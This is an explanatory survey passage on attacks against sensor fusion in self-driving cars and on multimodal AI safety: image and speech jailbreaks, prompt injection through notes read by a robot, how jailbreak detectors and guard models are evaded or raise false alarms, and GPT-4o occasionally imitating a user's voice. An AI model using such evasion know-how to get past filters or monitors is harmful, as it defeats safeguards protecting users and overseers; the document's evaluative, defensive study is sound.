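Combining sensors makes it harder for an attack on just one of them to succeed. Hiding a car from the LiDAR may achieve nothing if the camera still detects it. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues cite benchmarks including *Unity is Strength?* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven fused detectors and five single-sensor ones against 11 kinds of attack.

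To measure how well other sensors protect positioning from false satellite signals, Shen and colleagues studied the software that Baidu's Apollo system uses to combine satellite positioning, LiDAR and inertial sensors. They estimated the largest error that false signals could cause at different moments in a recorded drive. In 71% of cases, even the most effective signals moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres. The error would have to exceed 90 centimetres to take the car off the road, and reach about 2.4 metres to take it into the opposite lane.

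But researchers have seldom tested attacks against sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues tabulated, only 4 had been evaluated under fusion. The success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of how well those attacks would work on a vehicle that combines its sensors, where many of the rates would probably be lower. With so few tests, there is also little evidence about which fused designs would resist an attacker who expected fusion.

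### When one sensor takes over

In a few of Shen and colleagues' cases, the false satellite signals moved the estimate by more than 2 metres. The error grew exponentially until the filter relied mainly on the false signals and rejected its other inputs. The researchers call this a "take-over" effect, and it appeared only when the filter's position estimate was already relatively uncertain, for example because of sensor noise.

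The equations show how this can happen. Suppose the prediction's uncertainty rises from 10 to 50 centimetres, while the uncertainty of each reading stays at 10 centimetres. The filter now accepts readings up to about 1 metre from the prediction, and K rises from 0.5 to 0.96. A satellite reading that is wrong by 90 centimetres passes the check and moves the estimate by 87 centimetres. Because the filter treats that reading as precise, its uncertainty falls back to about 10 centimetres. When the LiDAR then supplies the correct position, 87 centimetres away, the filter rejects it as an outlier.

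The consistency check compares each reading with the filter's estimate instead of comparing the sensors directly with each other. The attacker has already moved that estimate, so the check rejects the true reading and accepts the false one.

Shen and colleagues built an attack on this effect and tested it on six recorded drives. With up to two minutes and the best settings for each recording, at least 97% of attempts produced errors large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% produced errors large enough to put it in the opposite lane. With settings chosen in advance by a more practical method, the success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. An attacker would have to follow the car and track its position accurately, and the tests did not involve a car in traffic. Even so, the system kept the position error from most attacks within half a metre but usually failed against this attack,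 which exploited its moments of uncertainty.

Feature-level fusion has a related weakness. Cheng and colleagues altered only what the camera recorded, not the LiDAR data. They expected this to be difficult because LiDAR-only detectors locate objects considerably better than camera-only ones, so a fused network should depend less on its camera. They tested six fused models and one camera-only model. On average, the confidence score for the object they tried to hide fell from 0.728 to 0.156.

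A printed pattern on the road made one fused model miss nearby objects but had no effect on another, although a pattern on the target object worked against every model. The LiDAR data contained evidence of the hidden object, but nothing forced the network to use it. Cheng and colleagues argue that a fused model is only as secure as its most vulnerable input. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since Baidu's positioning filter withstood most false satellite signals, but it is a reasonable warning about networks that merge their inputs internally, as multimodal language models do.

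### When one object fools every sensor

Redundancy depends on the assumption that an attacker can't affect all the sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption with specially shaped objects, including a traffic cone that looked slightly worn. An object's shape affects how it looks and how it reflects laser light, so one object could mislead both the camera and the LiDAR.

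The attack, which assumes full knowledge of the detection software, succeeded more than 90% of the time on recorded driving scenes against the sensor fusion used in two open-source driving systems. A LiDAR mounted on a vehicle missed a 3D-printed version of the altered object in 107 of 108 frames. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal one. The researchers tested the printed objects against both sensors together only in a miniature setting, where 85% to 90% of attempts succeeded, so the collision rate is better evidence about the software than about real roads.

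Adding a third sensor can defeat an attack designed for two. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared an earlier attack on cameras and LiDAR with a new one that also affected radar. They used 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar signals and counted a car as detected if the detector for any of the three sensors found it.

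| Share of cases in which the car was still detected | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack on camera and LiDAR | 51% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| New attack on all three sensors | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

The earlier attack almost blinded the camera and halved the LiDAR's detection rate, but the radar still detected every car. This is strong evidence that redundant sensors help against an attacker who overlooks one of them, but an attacker who plans for all three removes most of the benefit.

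Zhu and colleagues also tested the new attack with a real vehicle approaching a parked car. Before the attack, each sensor detected the parked car in at least 97% of frames. During the attack, the LiDAR detected it in 4%, the camera in 7% and the radar in none. If those failures were independent, at least one sensor would detect the car in

1 − (0.96 × 0.93 × 1.00) ≈ 11%

of frames, and the measured figure was 10%. Redundancy still helped slightly, but each sensor failed so often that combining them made little difference. The vehicle detected the car more often at close range, in 24% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, which may be too late to brake. As in Cao and colleagues' study, the attacker knew the system's design, and could also choose the place and the weather.

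Counting an object as real if any sensor detects it is the most cautious rule against hidden objects, but it makes phantom objects easy to create. An attacker who fully controls one of three sensors can make the system accept a phantom even if the other two work perfectly.

| Rule for accepting an object | Phantom in one sensor | Real object hidden from one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects it | Attack works | Attack fails |
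| At least two detect it | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| All three detect it | Attack fails | Attack works |

A majority rule stops both attacks, but an attacker who controls two sensors can defeat it in either direction. Designers also can't always use a simple vote, because the sensors differ in reliability. A camera's failure to detect a pedestrian at night, for example, is weak evidence that nobody is there.

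An attacker can also make sensors agree on false information without controlling all of them. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes false LiDAR points that remain consistent with the camera's view. A camera estimates direction much better than distance, so its data may not contradict a false distance if the direction is correct. The attack fooled both LiDAR-only and fused systems, across six designs. Three specialised defences also failed to detect it, including the check for blocked views that had worked well against an earlier LiDAR attack.

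### Checks against a separate source

A check is harder to fool if it compares two estimates that don't influence each other. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack on LiDAR positioning and proposes a defence of this kind. In simulation, the attack succeeded in an average of 87.2% of attempts against three positioning programs. Two of them, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, already combined LiDAR with inertial sensors, so blending in data from a sensor that wasn't attacked did not protect them.

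The defence uses inertial sensors without blending them. It calculates the vehicle's movement from these sensors alone, then compares the result with the movement that the positioning program reports:

D = w₁ × (difference in direction) + w₂ × (difference in speed)

If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores the positioning program and navigates by its inertial sensors. When the attack ends, it restarts the program from its current estimated position. In simulation, the check detected 97% of the errors that spoofing caused, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It also suppressed the sudden position errors that the attack otherwise produced in FAST-LIO2.

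These results come from attacks that nobody had designed to avoid the check. The weights w₁ and w₂ are also hard to choose for a route the vehicle hasn't driven before. Inertial navigation can substitute only temporarily because its small errors accumulate.

The share of correct alarms would be much lower in ordinary driving, where attacks are rare. Suppose half the moments in the test were attacks. The published figures would then imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If only one moment in 10,000 were an attack, the share of alarms that were correct would be

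(0.97 × 0.0001) / (0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.04 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.24%

or about one in 400. Requiring a disagreement to last for several seconds could remove many false alarms, at the cost of a slower response.

*Trustworthy Sensor Fusion against Inaudible Command Attacks in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Guan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that compares voice commands with images from a car's two front cameras and rejects commands that don't fit the scene. For example, it should reject an ultrasonic "stop" command sent while the car is moving safely along a motorway. The system classified 92.25% of cases correctly on an artificial dataset of "go" and "stop" scenes.

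The camera is a separate source, so an attacker with an ultrasonic loudspeaker can't easily change what it records. But its view of the road can only show whether a command is plausible, not who gave it. An attacker's "stop" would pass this check where stopping looks reasonable, and a genuine command might look wrong if the driver suddenly felt ill.

### Why a picture need not match its question

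A chatbot has no equivalent of two sensors measuring the same car. People often attach a picture because it contains information that their text doesn't. Someone who uploads a photograph of a cat and asks for a birthday poem, for example, isn't describing the photograph. Mismatches between the two inputs are therefore normal, and many requests have no overlapping content to compare.

To judge how informative a mismatch is, divide its probability in an attack by its probability in an honest request:

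P(mismatch | attack) / P(mismatch | honest)

For the inertial check, with the assumed false-alarm rate of 4%, this ratio is 0.97 / 0.04 ≈ 24, so an alarm is strong evidence of an attack. For a chatbot, suppose that the picture and text are about different subjects in 60% of jailbreaks and 50% of honest requests. The ratio is then 1.2, so a mismatch is almost no evidence of a jailbreak.

Agreement between two inputs doesn't show that a request is safe, because the same user usually supplies both. In the *Omni-SafetyBench* tests, the typed text referred directly to the harmful phrase in the picture or recording, so the inputs agreed, but the combined request was still harmful.

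Some detectors make a narrower comparison. *MirrorCheck* (Fares and colleagues, 2024) gives the model's description of a picture to an image generator and compares the generated image with the original. If someone has altered a photograph of a cat so that the model describes a toaster, the generated image will show a toaster and clearly won't match the photograph. The shared fact being checked is what the picture shows. The method is poorly suited to a picture of a written jailbreak, because the model can describe that picture accurately and still follow the request.

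*JailGuard* (Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes several altered copies of an input and compares the model's answers to them. It relies on jailbreaks being more fragile than ordinary requests, since a small change can turn a harmful answer into a refusal. In tests covering 15 kinds of attack, its accuracy was about 83% for images and 86% for text. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms. If both error rates for images were 17%, the detector would flag about one in six harmless requests, which is too many for a popular chatbot.

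Comparing altered copies of an input should work best against pictures an attacker has subtly changed, because these attacks often fail after small alterations. It should work less well against written instructions, because words remain readable after moderate blurring or cropping. An attack that survives a change of view, as some of Burbano and colleagues' signs did, may also survive a detector's alterations.

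Attackers may also design inputs to evade the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting altered images and bypassed all of them. Those methods protected image classifiers, not chatbots, but the result shows why a detection rate measured on existing attacks can be misleading. A more useful test measures the rate again when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

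Consistency checks are more likely to work against prompt injection, where an outsider usually controls only part of the input. In Samarakoon and colleagues' experiment with notes on a robot's table, comparing the robot's plan with the original command stopped most attacks. This check works because the outsider can change the note but not the operator's command, which the plan should carry out regardless of what is written on the note.

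The voice defence that Liu and colleagues tested also had something definite to compare, since one request should normally come from one speaker. It raised far more false alarms in meetings than in streets or parks, probably because recordings of meetings often contain several people's speech even without an attack. The comparison can therefore be impractical in some places, even if it is useful in others.

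### What a useful check needs

A consistency check needs two sources that the same attacker can't easily control at once. Both sources must measure the same fact, and the check's designers need to know how much the sources can differ when neither is under attack, so that they can set a threshold. The cases above meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Comparison | Could one attacker control both? | Shared fact | Honest disagreement |
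|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR position and inertial sensors | Would need a separate attack on each | The vehicle's movement | Measurable, but varies by route |
| Voice command and road view | Difficult for an outsider | Whether the command suits the road | Hard to define |
| Robot's plan and operator's command | An outsider controls only the note | The task | Low for simple tasks |
| User's picture and question | Yes, the user supplies both | Often none | Very common |

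Separate sensors may not be independent. Sound that disturbs a vehicle's inertial sensor can also blur its camera's picture, and a single traffic cone affected both camera and LiDAR. Whether one sensor can be used to check another depends on whether a single action by the attacker can change both readings in a consistent way.

A robot with a camera and a depth sensor can meet all three conditions. Suppose a language model looks at the camera picture and concludes that the nearest obstacle is 2 metres away, with a typical error of 20 centimetres. The depth sensor measures 0.6 metres, with a typical error of 2 centimetres. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two should be

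√(0.20² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.20 metres

The actual difference is 1.4 metres, about seven times the typical difference, so the robot should stop. If the threshold is four times the typical difference and errors follow a bell curve, about one comparison in 16,000 would cause an alarm when there is no attack. At ten comparisons a second, that is one alarm every 26 minutes, which is tolerable if the robot only pauses to look again. Real errors fit a bell curve less well, because glass and shiny surfaces can mislead depth sensors, so the designers would have to measure how much the inputs disagree in the places where the robot works.

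A check like this could help in Burbano and colleagues' corridor test, because a printed sign can change the model's conclusion without changing the distance to the vehicle in front. But separate software has to make the comparison and be able to stop the robot. If the depth reading is just another input to the model, the system is fusing the inputs again, and the model could give the sign more weight than the measurement.

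The depth sensor would not help check the notes on the robot's table. It can measure the distance to the blue basket, but that distance doesn't show whether the operator wants the fruit in it.

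## What changes when one model takes in and produces every modality?

The robot's depth sensor could act as a check because separate software compared its reading with the language model's conclusion. An any-to-any model leaves less room for such checks because one network takes in text, images, audio and video and produces several of them. Developers therefore have fewer places to inspect what passes between parts of the system.

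### Two ways to build a voice assistant

In a cascaded assistant, only text passes between the speech recogniser, the language model and the synthesiser that reads the reply aloud. An any-to-any model turns the sound into vectors and generates its spoken reply from its internal state.

Transcription keeps only the words in a recording, which removes most of an attacker's options. The transcript is also an obvious place for developers to apply a text filter, which then receives exactly the same text as the language model. If a model takes in audio directly, developers can still run a separate speech recogniser and filter its transcript, but the model never receives that transcript. When the recogniser makes a mistake, the filter checks a different message from the one the model answers.

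The cascade is slower and loses information. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported an average delay of 5.4 seconds for its earlier voice mode, a cascade built around GPT-4, and 0.32 seconds for the new model, which took in sound directly. *Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models* (2024) pointed out that transcribing speech first lets research on text safety apply to it, but removes the tone of voice.

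### What a transcript leaves out

How much the missing tone matters depends on the task. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses this as a difference between two amounts of information. If A is a recording, T its transcript and Y the right answer to some task, then what only the sound can contribute is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a factual question the difference is close to zero. For detecting sarcasm it should be larger.

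Billa compared four direct speech models with cascades. For each of the three open models, one cascade used the same language model, so that differences would come mainly from how each system handled sound. The table shows accuracy on three tasks, with the strongest cascade in the first row.

| System | News topic | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 85.0% | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Ultravox | 83.3% | 39.8% | 57.7% |
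| Qwen2-Audio | 80.5% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81.5% | 30.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6% | 51.9% | 68.1% |

All three open models recognised emotion less well than a cascade whose language model received only a transcript. Only Gemini clearly did better with the audio, and only on sarcasm. So most of these models made poor use of tone, and transcription removed little that they would have used. Newer models may use tone better.

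Ultravox behaved almost like a cascade. When it and its matching cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript in the internal states of direct models, and removing that text information damaged the models' performance. A model like this makes something close to a transcript, but an outside filter can't read it. That may also help explain why written jailbreaks still work when a synthetic voice reads them aloud.

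The cascades lost less accuracy in noise. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the strongest cascade.

But a cascade's performance depends on how accurate its recogniser is. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) tested assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. In Indian languages other than Hindi, replacing the recogniser's transcripts with correct ones improved a measure of tool use by at least 24%. A recogniser made for Indian languages recovered roughly half of the performance lost to transcription errors. *VoiceBench* (2024) found that cascades beat every open direct model by more than 20 points on spoken instructions, so removing the text stage came with a considerable loss of ability in the early direct models.

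Some requests are risky only because of who is speaking. One example from Wang and colleagues' VoxSafeBench test is a child asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The words are harmless, so a filter that reads the transcript has nothing to catch. The strongest direct models usually answer correctly when asked whether the speaker is a child. Yet they often fail to act on that cue when answering the request itself, even though the researchers had reminded them that voices and background sounds might matter.

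Text models responded appropriately when the transcript included a note such as "the speaker is a child". The researchers used these notes to check their test questions and did not propose them as a defence, but the result suggests that a cascade could recover some of the lost safety information if a separate detector wrote it into the transcript.

Safety filters have a similar difficulty with sound. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) built 24,000 spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn, and asked six audio models to rate the dialogues' safety from the transcript, the recording or both. The recordings contained evidence of harm that the transcripts lacked, but adding them to the transcripts did not always help and sometimes made a model's judgement worse.

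### Pictures turned into captions

Developers can apply the same idea to images, by having a model describe a picture and then answer from the description. The best-known version is ECSO, which Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, introduced as a defence that needs no extra training. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the request with the picture in view.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
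3. Otherwise, it writes a caption of the picture with the user's question in mind.
4. It answers again from the caption alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

For pictures that contained the harmful part as written words, LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers rose from 48.1% to 90.3%. Both figures are averages of the results published for eight categories. The paper prints a starting average of 31.7%, which doesn't match those results. Across five models and three sets of ordinary questions, the self-check raised a false alarm at most 4.6% of the time. General ability hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the models rarely reached the captioning step.

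Removing the picture explains only part of ECSO's improvement. In a second test, the typed request was harmful and the picture was harmless. ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from about 20% to 91.8%, and the share was still 85.6% when the picture was kept alongside the caption. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the second attempt, with its caption and its instruction to answer safely. Removing the picture helped more when the picture itself contained the harmful part.

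*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that converts every picture, including harmless ones, into text. Four small Qwen3.5 models wrote captions, and a separate text model, Qwen3-4B, answered from the captions alone. The scores are averages over five safety tests and six tests of visual ability, and higher is better in both. "Base" marks models without the usual training to follow instructions.

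| Model | Safety, from picture | Safety, from caption | Visual ability, from picture | Visual ability, from caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.2 | 38.7 | 48.5 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 35.0 | 38.8 | 46.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 38.3 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 44.3 |

Visual ability scores fell by 5 to 11 points. The loss was worst on tests where small details matter, such as MMVP, where the 4B model's score dropped from 60.7 to 35.3.

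Safety improved slightly for the two Base models but fell by 12 and 18 points for the other two. After conversion, the text model makes the decision, so conversion helps only if that model is safer than the one it replaces and the caption includes whatever makes the request harmful. In a later test that kept the captions fixed, the larger Qwen3-14B text model scored 4.7 points higher on safety than Qwen3-4B.

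Ma and colleagues' own method keeps the image and trains the model to write a caption before answering, with rewards for captions that support a safe decision. On the 4B-Base model, this raised the safety score for caption-first answers from 40.4 to 59.4 without reducing its visual ability. The ordinary 4B model's caption-first score rose from 50.4 to 57.1, barely above the 57.0 it had scored before training when it answered without a caption.

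ECSO also helps when a request includes sound. *Omni-SafetyBench* reports that it cut MiniCPM-o 2.6's harmful answers from 61% to 34% when requests combined a picture, speech and typed text. It did not reduce harmful answers to text-only requests.

### Counting the combinations

With four types of input, each either present or absent, the number of possible combinations is

2⁴ − 1 = 15

after leaving out the case with no input at all. If the model can reply with text, an image or speech, one at a time, there are 15 × 3 = 45 pairings of input and output. Allowing mixed replies gives 15 × 7 = 105. Over two turns, even the single-output version allows 45 × 45 = 2,025 sequences.

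These figures count cases to test and do not measure risk. A model that refuses equally well in all 45 pairings is no less safe than a text-only model with the same refusals. The cases overlap heavily, because a spoken sentence often affects a model much as the typed one does. The count still matters because a developer who tests only a few pairings can't assume that the others behave the same way.

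Existing tests cover fewer input combinations than they appear to. *Omni-SafetyBench* presents each request in 24 forms, but covers only nine of the 15 input combinations because every mixed form includes typed text. It therefore leaves out one of the most natural uses of a phone assistant, pointing the camera at an object and asking about it aloud.

### When the answer is a picture or a voice

Unlike a written answer, a spoken one can do harm through whose voice it uses as well as what it says. For example, a fraudster could use a convincing copy of a daughter's voice to say, "I've lost my wallet, can you send me some money?" A filter that reads a transcript of the output would let this through because the words are ordinary. A faked photograph of a real event has no transcript, and a filter that reads only the user's request can't check what the generated image shows.

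OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports that, on rare occasions during testing, the model replied in an imitation of the user's voice. It could copy the voice because the user's recording was part of the sequence it was continuing. An ordinary cascade could hardly fail this way, because its synthesiser usually receives only text.

OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices and added a classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and blocks speech that departs from the chosen voice. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure. Its precision in English was 96%, so about one alarm in 25 was false. Unlike most comparisons between a chatbot's inputs, this check has a definite right answer, because the reply should be in the voice the user selected. The check would not help in a product designed to copy voices.

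OpenAI checked the content of speech largely through text, running its existing filter over transcripts of what users said and what the model replied. GPT-4o responded safely to requests for disallowed content 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. Transcripts are a sensible way to catch harmful words, but they don't record a threatening tone or a copied voice. The monitor on OpenAI's ChatGPT image generator, by contrast, also examines the finished picture.

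A model's output can also become input. In a conversation, the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, and when agents work together, one agent's output is another's input. In a cascade, this output always returns as text, so the same filter can check it every time. In an any-to-any model, it may return as an image or a recording, and a filter that checks only user uploads would miss it.

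Repeated exchanges also give a filter more chances to fail. If it misses 5% of harmful outputs and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten harmful outputs gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Misses are unlikely to be fully independent, since a filter that misses one item will probably miss others like it. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with pictures and sound. *Omni-SafetyBench* scores single replies, and Wang and colleagues test instructions returned by a tool, but the tool's output is text.

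### Does safety training spread?

A developer could avoid testing every combination of modalities if safety training on one combination protected the others. *Omni-SafetyBench* examined this by training copies of MiniCPM-o 2.6 on four existing safety datasets, two of text only and two of pictures and text. The table shows the share of harmful answers after training on one dataset of each kind.

| Form of the request | Before training | After text-only training | After picture-and-text training |
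|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 15.6% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Words in a picture, with typed text | 62.3% | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Speech with typed text | 49.8% | 26.8% | 16.9% |
| Words in a picture, speech and typed text | 61.3% | 40.1% | 25.2% |

To compare forms with different starting points, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect safety score the training covered:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

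The picture-and-text training raised the score for words in a picture from 0.29 to 0.78, which is 69% of the distance from 0.29 to 1 (0.49 / 0.71). It covered 57% of the distance for speech and 51% for the three inputs together. The text-only training covered 48% for typed requests, 37% for speech and about 25% for the two forms with pictures.

The paper treats this as a failure to generalise, because each dataset helped most on the combination it contained. That is fair for the text-only training, but it somewhat understates how well the picture-and-text training generalised, which included no audio and still cut harmful answers to speech by two thirds. The second picture-and-text dataset gave almost the same result for speech, so this was probably not a quirk of one dataset.

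To add the missing combinations to the training data, the team converted one text dataset and one picture dataset into other forms, including speech, and trained new copies on each. Training on the matching form worked only slightly better than training on the original data, and the gains were smallest when picture, speech and text were combined. Training on any of the four original datasets also lowered a general ability score from 44.8% to between 42.6% and 44.0%. Since the safety requests were all harmful, the experiment didn't measure how often the retrained models would refuse harmless ones.

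### Guards for every modality

Developers can also leave the model as it is and have a second model screen its inputs. For speech alone, such guards have had modest success. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested one on ten open models, where it lowered the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 16.5%. The guard was better at stopping plainly malicious speech than requests hidden in an innocent-looking story. With a second defence, models refused substantially more harmless requests.

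In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) presented what they describe as the first family of guard models for text, images, video and audio together. They collected more than 210,000 examples, had larger models explain why each was safe or unsafe, and trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni to make the same judgment and give reasons. On 15 benchmarks, the larger version, OmniGuard-7B, mostly matched or beat much bigger models.

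Many of the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100. OmniGuard-7B averaged 77.2 on text and 74.9 on images, compared with 69.9 and 66.3 for GPT-4o. On a benchmark made for video generators, which is relevant to what a model produces, OmniGuard-7B scored 71.8 and GPT-4o scored 49.9. OmniGuard-7B's audio results varied widely. It scored 87.8 on written requests read aloud by a synthetic voice, but only 43.7 on a collection of toxic speech.

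To test generalisation, the researchers left each modality out of the safety training in turn and tested the guard on it. Averaged over all four modalities, the F1 score was 77.5 for those included in training and 75.8 for those left out. (The paper's printed averages, 81.8 and 79.4, omit audio.) A loss of under two points is encouraging, but the underlying model could already process all four modalities, so the guard only had to apply its safety training to a new kind of input. Part of the audio test also consisted of spoken versions of a text benchmark, and the guard did worse on that part when its training included no text.

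*Omni-UBench* set a harder test, comparing 15 models and guards on samples from 37 sources. OmniGuard-7B wrongly flagged only 2% to 5% of ordinary harmless requests. But it caught only 8% of cases in which a harmless text and a harmless picture were harmful in combination, although its designers had given such cases as a reason for building it. The 15 systems averaged 39% on these cases. MiMo-V2.5, a general model not specially trained as a guard, had the best overall score.

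A high detection rate can be misleading if the false alarm rate isn't reported with it. The guard MultiGuard caught 98% of harmful videos, far more than any other guard, but it also flagged 55% of requests in which the researchers replaced the video with a blank one. To test for subtler false alarms, they paired harmless videos with harmless instructions worded like those in known jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. The last column of the table gives the share of these pairs that each system wrongly flagged.

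| System | Harmful video alone, caught | Harmful video with text, caught | Harmless video with suspicious wording, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 65% | 79% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 59% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 26% | 53% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Omni, before guard training | 13% | 68% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Omni, after guard training | 46% | 92% | 37% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, before guard training | 15% | 43% | 12% |
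| MiniCPM-o 4.5, after guard training | 51% | 93% | 74% |

The guard training for Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o used text, images and audio but no video, so any improvement on video had to carry over from the other three. Both models improved a great deal. On video alone, they outperformed OmniGuard-7B, which had been trained on video but not on this collection, so training on a modality evidently doesn't guarantee good performance on new examples of it.

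However, much of MiniCPM-o's improvement seems to be a reaction to wording. Before the training, it flagged 43% of harmful videos with text and 12% of harmless ones with similar wording, so it was about 3.6 times as likely to flag a harmful one. Afterwards it flagged 93% and 74%, a ratio of about 1.3. It caught more than twice as many harmful requests, but on requests worded like these, a flag became much weaker evidence of harm.
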